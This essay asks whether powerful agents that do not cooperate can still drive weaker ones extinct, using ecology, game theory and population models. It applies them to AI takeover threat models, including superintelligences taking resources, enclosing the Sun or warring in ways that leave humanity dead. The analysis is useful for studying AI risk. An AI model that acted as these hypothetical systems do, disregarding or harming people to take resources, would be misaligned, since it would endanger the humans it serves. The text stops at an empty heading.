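# Whether powerful agents that do not cooperate with one another can still drive weaker agents to extinction

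## The claim, its terms and its premises

Powerful agents can destroy a weaker group by agreeing to do so, but they may also be able to destroy it without agreeing on anything, if each, acting alone, takes part of what the group lives on. For example, suppose ten herding families graze cattle on a plain where a band of foragers lives on the seeds of the wild grass. Only the families have horses and rifles. No family wishes the foragers harm, but each adds cattle when it can. If the herds eat the grass before it seeds, and the foragers have nowhere else to go, the foragers starve.

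Some people respond to warnings of an AI takeover by saying that many AI systems with different goals would not act together. The blogger xuenay (2016) described, and expressed doubt about, an early version of this argument in which humanity plays the AIs off against one another. The question here is how safe weaker agents would be if AI systems did not cooperate; whether they would cooperate is a separate debate.

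### Strong agents and the ways they can cooperate

Strong agents are those that can each take contested resources from any weak agent, and weak agents are those that cannot stop them. An agent may be a family, a firm, a state or an ant colony. Many such agents are highly cooperative internally, but the question concerns only how strong agents relate to one another. The boundary between agents is harder to define for software, which anyone can copy. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, count any number of AI instances working toward the same end as parts of one AI. By that definition, a million copies with a single goal would be one strong agent, however many machines they ran on.

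Cooperation among the strong can mean four things. The herding families would have a joint plan against the weak if they agreed to drive the foragers off. They would have agreed restraint if they capped the size of the herds. They have peace if they do not raid one another, and they have enforced common law if a council punishes offences such as cattle theft. A group can have one of these and lack another. If the families never raid one another and the council punishes theft, but nobody has capped the herds, the families have peace and law but the grass still disappears. Even a cap might not help the foragers, since a herd small enough to stay well fed may still leave too little seed for people. "No cooperation", used without qualification, means that all four are missing.

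### Extinction and its neighbours

A group is extinct when all its members have died and left no living descendants. If most of the foragers starve but a few survive, their population has collapsed. If they work for the herding families and marry into them, the herders have absorbed them, but their descendants are alive. If their language and customs vanish but the people survive, they have lost their culture. They may also live for centuries at the herders' mercy, with no say in where they camp or what they eat. This is disempowerment, a lasting loss of influence over one's own future.

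Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, make similar distinctions for humanity as a whole. By their definition, a catastrophe that killed billions would not be extinction if anyone survived. People could also permanently lose any real influence over the course of civilisation while remaining numerous and prosperous. They say extinction needs a separate argument because people live in many places, depend on infrastructure to different degrees and can sometimes adapt after their institutions fall. Explaining how machines might wreck the world economy does not explain how they would kill everyone.

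### Three readings of the claim

The claim that strong agents that do not cooperate with one another can drive weaker agents to extinction has at least three readings. It may mean only that this is possible, which one well-documented case would establish. It may mean that, under stated conditions, extinction follows unless something else intervenes. Or it may mean that the weak are no safer with uncooperative strong agents than with cooperative ones.

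Rivalry among powerful agents can make weaker agents safer without ruling out their extinction. For example, rivalry among herders might save the foragers nine times in ten but fail to save them the tenth. People who take comfort in the number of AI systems usually mean that rivalry lowers the risk, so a single extinction in history does not refute them.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave a reason to accept the comparison in a comment on Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?*. He guessed that killing humanity would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources, and that keeping the Earth livable would delay it by closer to a month than a year. Nobody has measured these quantities, but if he is right, even a faint preference for human survival would be enough for the AI to spare humanity. If the AI were at war with a peer, however, moving a couple of days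 faster could give it a much larger share of resources, even though this would add almost nothing to what all the AIs together will ever have. Christiano thought this kind of conflict was the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. Soares replied that he did not expect drawn-out fights over resources, and suspected that they disagreed about how hard it is for a single AI to gain a decisive advantage. More generally, Christiano's reasoning shows that a powerful agent may lose a lot if it alone spares weaker agents, even when powerful agents as a group would lose little by sparing them.

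### The argument

The claim that extinction happens by default rests on four premises.

1. The strong can use something the weak need, or the weak themselves.
2. Each strong agent gains by taking more, whatever the others do.
3. What the strong do to one another does not stop their total take before the weak fall below subsistence, the least amount of food, land, energy and other goods on which an agent can live and reproduce.
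4. The weak cannot save themselves by defence, refuge, trade, ownership, law or being needed.

The second premise says that taking more is a dominant strategy, which in game theory means the best choice for an agent whatever the others do. The standard illustration comes from *The Tragedy of the Commons* by the biologist Hardin (1968), though William Forster Lloyd, a political economist at Oxford, had already asked in 1832 why the cattle on English commons were so stunted (Econlib). Hardin imagined an open-access pasture, where no one can exclude others from grazing animals. A herder who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds, which Hardin set at nearly +1, but bears only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing, because all the herders share it.

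Suppose ten herders share a pasture, and each extra animal does damage worth 2, spread evenly among them. A herder who adds an animal gains 1 and loses 0.2, so he is 0.8 better off than if he had not added it, whether or not the others add animals. But if all ten add one, each gains 1 and loses 2, which leaves each of them 1 worse off than if nobody had added any. This is a tragedy of the commons, in which individually sensible choices ruin a shared resource.

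Hardin's herders ruin themselves. The foragers on the plain are in a worse position, because their hunger does not harm the herding families and so gives no family even a small reason to stop.

Why the conclusion follows is a matter of addition. Let the plain yield *R* units of plant food in a year, let the foragers need *m* units, and let the families take *x₁*, *x₂* and so on up to *x₁₀*. The foragers can live on the plain only while

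*R* − (*x₁* + *x₂* + … + *x₁₀*) ≥ *m*.

Under the first premise, the herds and the foragers depend on the same resource, *R*. Under the second, the amount each family takes, *x*, grows. Under the third, neither conflict nor bargaining among the families stops the total from growing in time, and under the fourth, the foragers can neither reduce the total nor find food elsewhere. The inequality has no term for whether the families coordinate. If *R* is 100 and *m* is 10, ten families taking 9.5 units each leave 5, half of what the foragers need. Any one family alone would leave 90.5.

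The shortage drives the group to extinction only if it lasts and reaches every place where members of the group live. One bad year would just reduce the group's numbers. If the strong instead want the weak themselves, as hunters want game, the group dies out when killing outpaces births for long enough.

### Where the objections strike

The first premise holds if the strong and the weak share even one need, but they may share none. Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future* raises the hope that machines, which need neither oxygen nor organic food, might go off to mine the outer planets and leave the Earth to humans. If they did, the first premise would fail and the rest would not matter. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case*, the shared need is energy. A person who wants everything red and a person who wants everything cubic have compatible aims,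 since everything could be a red cube, but they conflict if there is too little energy for both projects. Soares also names energy in *But why would the AI kill us?*, and adds that an indifferent AI could harvest both the Sun and the living world. If it enclosed the Sun to collect its light, the Earth would freeze even if the AI did nothing to humans directly.

Strong agents can also deprive weaker ones of something they need by spoiling it, without consuming it. Hardin treated pollution as the commons problem in reverse, in which people put waste into a shared resource instead of taking something out. Christiano thought a climate ruined by rapid industrialisation was a more important and more plausible scenario than the enclosed Sun.

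One objection to the second premise is that agents can have enough. A family with all the cattle it can tend gains nothing from another cow. *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case* also points out that a system can tend toward some outcome in many circumstances without seizing every opportunity to bring it about. Much of the literature on AI assumes that agents never have enough. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, states this assumption openly, as a "premise of insatiable goals", and concedes that it could be false. He defends it by arguing that almost any open-ended goal goes better with more resources, while technology can shrink human needs for land, food and energy only up to a point.

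Rivalry may also make it dangerous to take more resources. Albert Wenger's 2025 blog post *A Dark Forest of ASIs* (Continuations) compares a world of many artificial superintelligences (ASIs, systems far more capable than any human) to nuclear deterrence. An ASI that grew conspicuous would invite attack from the others, so each might stay small and avoid gathering too many resources. If Wenger is right, an agent does not always gain by taking more, and how the strong treat one another does limit how much they take. But a limit on each agent does not cap their total. In the example of the plain, each family took a modest amount, and together they took enough to starve the foragers.

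Hardin's essay contains an older form of the same objection. He wrote that an open pasture may work for centuries because tribal wars, poaching and disease keep the numbers of people and cattle well below what the land can carry, and that ruin begins once society becomes stable. His herders are therefore at peace, which is one of the four kinds of cooperation. A plain with no cooperation at all might be safer for the foragers than the one he described, if war between the herders leaves fewer cattle overall. Christiano's point about war between AIs supports the opposite conclusion, since a side at war may strip the land faster to win.

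The fullest case against the argument comes from Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, who grants that ASIs are indifferent to people and too strong to punish. In one of his models each ASI rules a territory, and people can move their production to a rival's. The local ASI may steal everything or skim, taking less so that people stay. Let stealing bring in *S* once and only *s* in every later round, after people have left, and let skimming bring in *T* each round, with *S* > *T* > *s*. If δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight the ASI gives to the next round's income relative to the present one's, skimming pays when

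δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

With payoffs of 10, 6 and 2, an ASI skims if δ is at least one half. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people cannot impose credible sanctions, they have no exit, and the ASI is short-sighted.

This denies both that taking more always benefits the taker and that the weak have no refuge. It depends on the ASI wanting what people produce (zinc, in Thompson's example). An ASI that wanted their land instead would lose nothing if they left. It also depends on each ASI having a monopoly on theft in its own territory, because under open access another can take whatever one leaves. In Thompson's separate model of ASIs with only a tenuous hold on human output, people produce just enough to live on, and the ASI either pays them in advance to produce more or ignores them. This result holds only because Thompson assumes that so little is not worth stealing.

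Weaker agents are protected as long as stronger agents need them. In a bargaining model, Mohseni finds that competition among AIs for human partners raises the human share, but only up to the fraction of an AI's output that depends on human cooperation. This limit falls to zero as that dependence does. His benchmark is whether people stay as well off as they were before AI, and a group can fall below that and still be far above subsistence.

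Other critics argue that powerful AIs would need property rights among themselves, and that these rights might also protect people. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that two AIs can respect each other's property without recognizing any human property, much as nobody calls a farmer a thief for taking eggs from his own hen.

The absence of refuge is probably the hardest part of the fourth premise to establish for a species spread over a whole planet. A researcher at RAND, an American research institute, writes in Scientific American that none of the AI extinction scenarios examined there could happen by accident, and lists an objective of causing extinction among the things an AI would need. Agents that only take what they can use have no such objective, so they would have to kill the last survivors as a side effect. That is conceivable if their industry keeps spreading or blocks the sunlight, but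 hard to believe if it stops growing while some habitable land remains.

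## How one population starves out another by using a shared resource

One population can wipe out another just by feeding, at least in the laboratory. If both need the same scarce resource and one can live on less of it, that population may multiply until the other starves. Ecologists call this competitive exclusion. The winners need not attack the losers or help one another.

The resource has to be limiting, meaning that a shortage of it stops a population from growing. Two species can breathe the same air indefinitely without depriving each other of oxygen. G. F. Gause, a biologist at the University of Moscow who ran the best-known experiments on competitive exclusion, quoted the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann on this point in *The Struggle for Existence* (1934). Boltzmann thought that living things struggle over the energy that becomes available as sunlight passes from the hot sun to the cold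 earth, rather than over basic substances, which are abundant in air, water and soil.

### The lowest level a population can live on

Suppose two kinds of algae live in a tank. Water carrying a nutrient flows in at a steady rate, and the overflow carries away some of the algae. Let *R* now stand for the concentration of nutrient left in the water. Sommer (1983), in *Algal Nutrient Competition in Continuous Culture*, gives the equation that biologists generally use for growth in these conditions. Growth rises with *R*, steeply at first, and then levels off towards a maximum rate, *r*. If the overflow removes cells at a rate *m*, which acts as their death rate, the population's growth rate per head is

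*rR*/(*K* + *R*) − *m*.

The constant *K* is the concentration at which cells multiply at half their maximum rate, so cells with a low *K* feed well even in poor water. The population holds steady when births equal deaths, that is, when *rR* = *m*(*K* + *R*). Solving for *R* gives

R* = *mK*/(*r* − *m*).

R* is the lowest resource level at which a population can maintain itself. The population grows when the resource is above R* and shrinks when it is below.

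For example, let *r* be 1 and *m* be 0.2 per day for both populations, and let *K* be 2 for the first and 6 for the second. R* is then 0.5 for the first population and 1.5 for the second. Their growth rates per head per day at four levels of nutrient are:

| Nutrient left in the water | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | +0.633 | +0.425 |
| 1.5 | +0.229 | 0 |
| 1 | +0.133 | −0.057 |
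| 0.5 | 0 | −0.123 |

While the nutrient is plentiful, both populations grow, and their growth uses it up. Once the level drops below 1.5, the second population starts to shrink. The first keeps growing and lowers the level further, until it reaches 0.5. At that level the second population shrinks by about 12% a day and falls from 1,000 cells to 1 in about 56 days. The cells in the first population do not help one another, and each would feed and divide in the same way if it were alone.

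Adding more competitors would not save the second population. Suppose a third kind of algae has a *K* of 4, which gives it an R* of 1. If it replaced the first population, the second would still die out, though it would take about 121 days to fall from 1,000 to 1. If all three shared the tank, the nutrient level would fall to 0.5 and the third population would die out too. In this model the nutrient always settles at the lowest R* among the competitors, so a new rival can lower the final level but never raise it. Algae do not fight, but fighting among the winners could raise their death rate and therefore their R*.

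### What an agreement would change

The first population could save the second by feeding and multiplying less, so that the nutrient level in the water stayed just above 1.5.

This would shrink the first population only a little. Suppose the incoming water carries 10 units of nutrient per litre, and each unit that the algae take up becomes one unit of algae. With 0.5 units left in the water, a litre supports 9.5 units of algae, and with 1.5 left it supports 8.5. So the first population would lose about a tenth of its bulk, plus whatever the second population took up.

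But if one cell of the first population broke the agreement and ate without restraint at a level of 1.5, it and its descendants would grow at a rate of 23% a day, doubling about every three days. If they started as one cell in a million and the level held, they would equal the rest in number in about two months. As they spread, they would pull the level back down towards 0.5, and the second population would starve. A single cell that restrained itself while the others did not would not save the second population, because the others would eat what it left.

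This is the position of Hardin's herders, with offspring in place of proceeds.

### Gause's experiments

Gause worked with *Paramecium*, a single-celled animal that eats bacteria. He put 20 *P. caudatum* and 20 of the smaller *P. aurelia* into tubes with 5 cubic centimetres of a salt solution in which the bacteria could not multiply. Every day he spun the animals to the bottom of the tube and replaced the old liquid with fresh liquid containing a fixed amount of bacteria. Every other day he also washed the animals to remove their waste. Before changing the liquid, he took out a tenth of it, counted the animals in the sample and destroyed them. He followed 21 tubes for 25 days, some with one species and others with two.

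Gause then repeated the work with less food and a better-balanced solution. Living alone, *P. aurelia* levelled off at 105 units of volume and *P. caudatum* at 64. In the mixed tubes, they had reached about 65 and 25 units by the fifth day. He calculated that a unit of *P. caudatum* ate 1.64 times as much as a unit of *P. aurelia*, so the two species together were eating as much as 106 units of *P. aurelia* would, which was practically all the food available.

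After that, one species could grow only if the other shrank. Each daily sample removed a tenth of both populations. *P. aurelia* grew back faster, so it replaced its losses and took some of the food that had supported *P. caudatum*. Gause reported that *P. caudatum* eventually disappeared. When he paired either species with *Stylonychia pustulata*, another single-celled animal, *Stylonychia* always lost.

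Food limited these populations, since doubling the bacteria roughly doubled the population each species reached alone. But food may not have determined which species won. Gause and two colleagues later found that waste from the bacteria he had used as food held *P. caudatum* back. Without those bacteria, *P. caudatum* multiplied faster than *P. aurelia*, though *P. aurelia* still tolerated waste better. Either species could win, depending on whether fast feeding or tolerance of waste mattered more.

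Gause's experiments with yeast are a clearer case of harm by pollution. Two species of yeast grew in the same tube until the alcohol they produced stopped their growth, while food remained. When the tubes let in some air, one species made 1.25 times as much alcohol for its volume as the other. It also held back the other species' growth 1.25 times as much as that species held back its own. Alcohol therefore explained practically all the competition between them. With almost no air, the ratios matched less well, at about 2.1 for alcohol and about 3.1 for the effect on growth, and he suspected that other waste products were involved.

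### Predicting the winner in advance

The ecologist David Tilman proposed that the species with the lowest R* for the limiting resource should win. Since researchers can measure how each species grows on its own, they can predict the winner before putting the species together.

In 1977 Tilman published 76 long-term experiments with two diatoms, algae that build their shells from silica. Both *Asterionella formosa* and *Cyclotella meneghiniana* need silicate and phosphate, and he varied the supply of one relative to the other. Measurements of each species grown alone had shown that *Asterionella* grew better than *Cyclotella* when phosphate was scarce. As predicted, *Asterionella* outcompeted *Cyclotella* when phosphate limited both species, and the reverse happened when silicate limited both. When each species ran short of a different nutrient, both survived.

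Tilman and colleagues then grew *Asterionella* with another diatom, *Synedra ulna*, at temperatures from 8 to 24°C (*Competition and nutrient kinetics along a temperature gradient*, 1981). They correctly predicted from each species' growth on silicate that *Asterionella* would displace *Synedra* below 20°C and be displaced by it above 20°C.

These results are better evidence for starvation than Gause's, because the prediction was based on the resource itself. Brauer, Stomp and Huisman (2012) list further controlled tests of the theory with algae, bacteria, floating animals and land plants. Tests outside the laboratory are rarer, and losing populations in a tank cannot move elsewhere or live on another resource.

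### How competitors live side by side

In 1961 the ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson pointed out that competitive exclusion seems to predict far less variety than we see in nature. Dozens of species of algae may float in the same lake, though they all need light and the same few nutrients. He called this the paradox of the plankton. He argued that conditions change before any species has time to eliminate the others. In the tank described above, exclusion takes about two months, and a lake can go from spring to summer in that time.

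Tilman's temperature experiments suggest that in a lake colder than 20°C for half the year and warmer for the other half, *Asterionella* would gain on *Synedra* in one season and lose ground in the next. But this variation does not protect a species if a bad season cancels everything it gained in a good one. The ecologist Peter Chesson showed that species can coexist through such variation if they can store their gains, for example as seeds, resting cells or long-lived adults.

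Competitors can also divide up resources. When Gause grew *P. caudatum* with a third species, *P. bursaria*, both survived. Macmillan's textbook figure *Competitive Exclusion or Coexistence?* attributes this to diet, because *P. bursaria* fed mainly on yeast while the other two species fed mainly on floating bacteria.

A population may also survive in places that its enemies have not reached. Gause cites scale insects in New Mexico, which live on shrubs across many thousands of square miles. Predators and parasites wipe out one colony after another, but wind and birds carry the young to new shrubs, where they start colonies that last until the enemies arrive.

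In Chesson's theory, two species can coexist if each can increase when it is rare and its competitor is common. This requires each species to limit its own growth more than it limits the other's. Two species that live on one resource in constant conditions cannot meet this requirement, and even a tiny difference in R* eventually determines which one survives. Species that eat different foods or grow in different seasons can meet it, because each then competes mostly with its own kind.

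Some weaker competitors last by spreading faster than the stronger ones. Suppose a plain consists of many patches, and the stronger competitor takes over any patch it reaches, even if the weaker one already lives there. Let *c₁* be the rate at which the stronger competitor's patches send out settlers, let *c₂* be the weaker one's rate, and let *m* be the rate at which either dies out in a patch it occupies. In the simplest model of this kind, the stronger competitor ends up with a fraction 1 − *m*/*c₁* of the patches. The weaker one survives only if

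*c₂* > *c₁*²/*m*.

If *m* is 0.1 and *c₁* is 0.2, the stronger competitor fills half the patches, and the weaker one survives only if *c₂* is above 0.4. If *c₁* rises to 0.3, the stronger competitor fills two-thirds of the patches, and the weaker one survives only if *c₂* is above 0.9. A weaker competitor with a *c₂* of 0.5 would therefore survive in the first case but die out in the second, even though a third of the patches would be empty at any moment.

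*Introduced species that overcome life history tradeoffs can cause native extinctions* (Catford, Bode and Tilman, 2018) uses a model of this type to explain how plants introduced by people could eliminate native ones. Under natural selection, species that compete more strongly usually spread more slowly. But people introduce the same plants repeatedly and in large quantities, often without their natural enemies, so these plants may both compete better and spread faster than native ones.

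The model also shows that the weak can die out even when there is empty land. But it assumes that they keep dying out in the places they hold and must keep settling new ones. A group that could stay permanently in a place the strong did not want would be safer than these plants.

### What introduced species have done

People have in effect run many experiments in competition by moving plants and animals around the world, and few have ended in extinction by competition. Davis (2003), in *Biotic Globalization*, concluded from theory and data that competition from introduced species was unlikely to be a common cause of extinction worldwide, or even within most local communities. He thought habitat loss and interactions between levels of the food chain, such as predation, were more likely causes.

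Sax and Gaines (2008), in *Species invasions and extinction*, found the same contrast on islands, where introduced predators have exterminated many native animals but introduced plants have exterminated few native plants. Oceanic islands now have about as many introduced plant species reproducing in the wild as native ones. New Zealand had 2,069 such introduced species and had lost only three native plants, The New York Times reported in 2008.

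Predators have done much more damage. Doherty, Glen and colleagues (2016), in *Invasive predators and global biodiversity loss*, linked 30 species of invasive mammalian predator to the extinction of 87 bird, 45 mammal and 10 reptile species, which is 58% of modern extinctions in those groups. The same predators endangered another 596 species, with cats, rodents, dogs and pigs threatening the most. They were not necessarily the only cause of these extinctions, but *Global Patterns and Drivers of Avian Extinctions* (2012) also found that invasive species had exterminated native birds mainly by eating adults, eggs and chicks.

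Overall counts of extinctions caused by invasive species combine the effects of competitors and predators. IPBES (2023), the intergovernmental body that assesses research on biodiversity, found that invasive species played a key role in 60% of global plant and animal extinctions and were the only cause in 16%, according to its factsheet *Invasive alien species affect protected areas and most natural ecosystems*. *Scientists' warning on invasive alien species* (2020) lists introduced species among the causes of 261 of 782 animal extinctions and 39 of 153 plant extinctions. Even the plant extinctions cannot all be attributed to competition, since grazing animals and insects also kill plants. According to the same article, introduced predators are far more likely than introduced competitors to exterminate native species.

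Competitors cause a lot of harm short of extinction. In IPBES's *Biological invasions on islands*, competition accounts for 24% of the ways invaders harm native species around the world, and predation for 18%. So competition is the more common kind of harm, though predation has caused many more known extinctions.

One likely reason is that a competitor usually has the advantage only in some conditions. A weed that wins on wet soil may lose on dry soil, where the native plant survives. Such differences matter less to a predator. "If you can eat something, you can eat it everywhere it lives," Sax told The New York Times. In Gause's tubes, the predator *Didinium* ate all the *P. caudatum* and then starved. On an island, rats and cats can switch to other food as one kind of prey becomes rare, so they may survive to eat the last of it.

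### Whether the extinctions are still to come

Some biologists reply that competition is slow and that many introduced plants arrived recently. They expect an extinction debt, meaning future extinctions that past events have already made unavoidable. *Alien plant invasions and native plant extinctions* (2016) puts the possible delay at several hundred years.

The R* calculation makes such delays plausible. In the tank, the second population needed three times as much nutrient as the first and fell from 1,000 to 1 in 56 days. If its *K* were 2.1 instead of 6, its R* would be 0.525, only slightly above the winner's 0.5, and the same fall would take about 900 days. Trees also live and die much more slowly than algae, and if the original rates were per decade instead of per day, the 56-day fall would take 560 years.

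Researchers have found delays of this kind after habitat loss. *Habitat fragmentation causes immediate and time-delayed biodiversity loss at different trophic levels* reports that, across 147 remnants of European grassland, the number of long-lived specialist plants in each remnant matched the past landscape better than the present one. This suggests that some of these plants are living on in places that can no longer support them. Short-lived specialist butterflies showed no such lag after about 40 years. The study shows that extinctions can lag behind their cause, but because the cause here was the break-up of the grassland, it does not show that introduced plants are about to exterminate native ones.

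The debt argument weakens the evidence from New Zealand, where more extinctions may follow the three recorded so far. But a lack of extinctions is still not evidence for competitive exclusion, because a native plant that will die out in 300 years may look the same today as one that will survive indefinitely. It would be better evidence if native plants kept declining in the places where an invader has been present longest.

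### What this means for the first two premises

The first premise is that the strong can use something the weak need. The experiments confirm that this can be enough to drive the weak to extinction, but only if the strong reduce the resource below the level the weak need to maintain their population (their R*) everywhere the weak live, and the weak have no substitute. Many species share a resource for thousands of years without one starving out the other.

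Exclusion in the tank favours the population that can live on less food, which need not be the stronger one. *P. aurelia* displaced *P. caudatum* despite being less than half its size. If the herding families' cattle stopped thriving while there was still enough seed for the foragers, grazing alone would not starve the foragers. Strong agents that need more of a resource than a weaker group would likewise leave enough for that group, unless they also took the rest by force or fenced it off.

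Introduced weeds are a mild test of what strong agents can do, because a weed may be only slightly better than its neighbours at getting water or light, while a farmer who clears a forest takes all the land at once. The study of bird extinctions lists habitat loss, driven largely by the spread of farming, among the main causes. It also mentions the severe effects of goats on Guadalupe Island and rabbits on Macquarie Island. Goats can ruin a bird's habitat without eating the same food as the bird. The premise is therefore easier to defend for agents that transform whole landscapes than for agents that compete over one nutrient.

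The second premise says that each strong agent gains by taking more. A population can keep taking more even if every member is easily satisfied, which answers the objection that agents can have enough. In the tank, a cell that has taken up enough nutrient divides, and its two daughters need twice as much. Members that hold back leave fewer descendants than those that do not.

This defence works only while the strong keep multiplying or expanding in some other way. Ten herding families that each wanted 50 cattle and had only enough children to replace themselves would stop at 500 cattle, even if the plain could feed more.

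## Whether fighting among the strong protects the weak

Suppose the herding families go to war. They raid one another's camps and kill the cattle, and nobody dares to graze the land between them. The foragers may then find more seed than in peacetime. But if the families also burn the grass to starve their enemies' herds, the foragers may find less.

War is the most obvious way the third premise might fail, because it could limit what the strong take soon enough to save the weak. Ecologists call it interference when competitors harm one another directly, by fighting or blocking access. The algae in the tank competed only by feeding, so the R* calculation left interference out.

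### Counting the places left

The Lotka–Volterra competition equations describe how two populations hold each other back, whether by feeding or by fighting. Each population has a limit, which is the number it would settle at if it lived alone. Let *K₁* now be the limit for the strong and *K₂* the limit for the weak, and let *N₁* and *N₂* be their current numbers. The growth rate per head is

*r₁*(1 − (*N₁* + *βN₂*)/*K₁*) for the strong, and

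*r₂*(1 − (*N₂* + *αN₁*)/*K₂*) for the weak.

Here *r₁* and *r₂* are the rates at which the populations grow when they have plenty of room. Each strong agent takes up *α* of the places where weak agents could live, and each weak agent takes up *β* of the places where strong agents could live. A population stops growing when its places run out.

If the strong have settled at *K₁* and only a few of the weak remain, the weak increase only if *αK₁* is less than *K₂*. Dividing both sides by *K₁K₂* gives

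1/*K₁* > *α*/*K₂*.

The left side is the share of the strong agents' room that one strong agent uses up, and the right side is the share of the weak agents' room that it uses up. So the strong must limit themselves more than they limit the weak. In Chesson's theory, the two coexist when this condition and the matching one for the weak both hold. Weak agents hardly affect strong ones, so we can set *β* to zero in what follows, and the weak then meet their condition automatically.

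For example, suppose the land could support 400 weak agents if there were no strong ones, and each strong agent reduces that number by 0.6. If the strong are at peace and settle at 1,000, the reduction is 600, which is more than 400, so the weak die out. If fighting keeps the strong at 500, the reduction is only 300, and the weak settle at 100. But if the fighting also ruins land, so that it could support only 250 weak agents even without the strong, a reduction of 300 is enough to make the weak die out.

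Fighting may also change how much each strong agent takes. Christiano worried that haste would make AIs at war less sparing. If each of the 500 survivors took up 0.9 places instead of 0.6, together they would take up 450 places, and the weak would die out even if the land were undamaged.

| | Number of strong | Places each takes up | Places for the weak | Places left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peace | 1,000 | 0.6 | 400 | −200 |
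| Fighting halves the strong | 500 | 0.6 | 400 | 100 |
| Fighting also ruins land | 500 | 0.6 | 250 | −50 |
| Each fighter takes more instead | 500 | 0.9 | 400 | −50 |

On undamaged land, with each strong agent taking up 0.6 places, the weak survive only if there are fewer than 667 strong agents. Fighting therefore has to remove more than a third of the strong and keep their number down. If *r₂* is 10% a year, a small remnant of the weak shrinks by 5% a year when the strong are at peace and number 1,000, and grows by 2.5% a year when they are at war and number 500. Each year of peace cancels two years of growth during war. If the strong switched quickly between these two numbers, they would have to spend more than two-thirds of the time at war for the weak to survive.

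These equations treat a population as a continuous quantity, but real populations consist of whole individuals, and the last few can die by chance. *Survival of the Weaker* (Gabel, Meerson and Redner, 2012) adds chance to a model of two competing species whose members also kill their own kind. Both species eventually die out, though this takes extremely long in large populations, and for some rates of growth and competition the less numerous species lasts longer. But in this model members of either species can kill members of the other, whereas the weak in the present argument cannot kill the strong.

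### Ants that stopped fighting

If fighting keeps a strong population down, the population should grow when the fighting stops. This appears to have happened in some ants. Workers of many species attack ants of their own species from other nests, but workers of the Argentine ant, *Linepithema humile*, rarely do. Mothapo and Wossler (2011), in *Behavioural and chemical evidence for multiple colonisation of the Argentine ant*, say that its nests have no territorial borders, especially where people have introduced the species. There the nests form supercolonies, whose workers tolerate one another across great distances.

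*The underdog invader*, drawing on work by Holway, Suarez and Case and by Tsutsui and colleagues, explains that this helps an invader because colonies that face no competition from their own species can grow extremely large and monopolise the resources around them. Other invasive ants live the same way. Tawny crazy ants in the southern United States form a single supercolony more than 2,000 kilometres across, and a supercolony of big-headed ants in north-eastern Australia extends for up to 3,000 kilometres.

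Buczkowski, Wang and Craig (2023), in *Behavioral assays reveal mechanisms of supercolony formation in odorous house ants*, call supercolonies perhaps the most important factor in the success of invasive ants. They studied the odorous house ant, a species native to North America. In natural habitats, its colonies typically have one nest, one queen and a small number of workers. In cities, its colonies have many nests and queens and form large supercolonies. But cities also differ from natural habitats in food, shelter and enemies, so peace between nests may not be the reason urban colonies are larger.

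Peace alone also does not explain which invaders do best. *Intraspecific differences in the invasion success of the Argentine ant Linepithema humile* (Seko, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2021) compared four supercolonies in Japan, one of which had been more successful than the others. Since all four were supercolonies, something else must explain the difference, which the paper linked to the range of foods the ants ate.

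How the peace began is also uncertain. The descendants of a few founders are genetically similar, and *Genetic diversity is positively associated with fine-scale momentary abundance* mentions the theory that such similarity makes social animals cooperate more. But in the invasive ant the paper examined, greater genetic diversity was associated with greater numbers.

Separate supercolonies of Argentine ants fight each other. According to *The Effect of Diet on Colony Recognition and Cuticular Hydrocarbon Profiles*, the borders between them are sharp, and the ants there are especially aggressive because earlier fights make workers fight harder in later ones. If each supercolony is one strong agent, war between these agents has not stopped the species from spreading to nearly every continent.

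Geometry may explain why this fighting does so little to hold the ants back. If 100 square territories, each a kilometre wide, fill a larger square and neighbours fight along every shared edge, the fronts total 180 kilometres. If the 100 nests merge into one supercolony, those fronts disappear, and the ants can fight only along the 40 kilometres around the outside. Most of them then live far from any enemy. As strong agents that fight only at their edges grow larger, they lose a smaller share of their members, so their wars protect the weak less.

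### The three-person duel

Fighting can also protect the weak, because the strong may be better targets for one another than the weak are. The economist Martin Shubik worked out the standard example, a duel between three people, in the 1950s. Archetti's *Survival of the Weakest in N-Person Duels and the Maintenance of Variation* applies it to evolving populations.

Suppose three players, A, B and C, shoot at one another and hit 80%, 60% and 40% of the time, and all three know these rates. The next shooter is always chosen at random, anyone who is hit is out, and the last player left wins. When only two remain, each player's chance of winning is his own hit rate divided by the sum of the two rates. A would beat C two times in three but B only four times in seven, so A shoots at B. B and C would each rather face the other than A, so both shoot at A, and nobody shoots at C while all three remain.

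The first hit comes from A four times in nine, because A's hit rate is 0.8 out of a total of 1.8. It then removes B and leaves C facing A, whom C beats one time in three. The other five times in nine, the first hit removes A and leaves C facing B, whom C beats two times in five. C's chance of winning is therefore

(4/9 × 1/3) + (5/9 × 2/5) = 0.370.

The same method gives B 0.333 and A only 0.296, so the worst shot wins most often and the best shot least often.

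Archetti also considers shots that hit the wrong opponent, as a way to represent competition for a shared resource, in which a competitor cannot harm one rival without harming the others. His formulas give these chances of winning:

| | A (hits 80%) | B (hits 60%) | C (hits 40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hits strike the wrong opponent | 0.296 | 0.333 | 0.370 |
| One hit in eight does | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
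| Half of hits do | 0.444 | 0.333 | 0.222 |

One stray hit in eight is enough to remove C's advantage. Once half the hits go astray, aiming makes no difference and each player wins in proportion to his skill.

By contrast, if a player who is attacked can shoot back in the same turn, C's chance rises to 0.399, because A and B do each other more damage. Adding a fourth player removes some of the protection. The second-worst shot now does best to shoot at the worst, so that he becomes the worst shot in the three-person duel that follows. Even so, when the four hit rates are 100%, 90%, 80% and 70%, the worst shot wins 34% of the time and the best wins 18%.

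C succeeds because C is only a somewhat worse shot than the others. If C hit 10% of the time instead of 40%, C would win about 13% of duels. If C had no gun, A and B would still shoot at each other first, but the survivor would then shoot C. The weak, as this argument defines them, are like a player without a gun. The rivalry delays their deaths, but it saves them only if the winner has no reason to kill them.

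### Rock, paper, scissors

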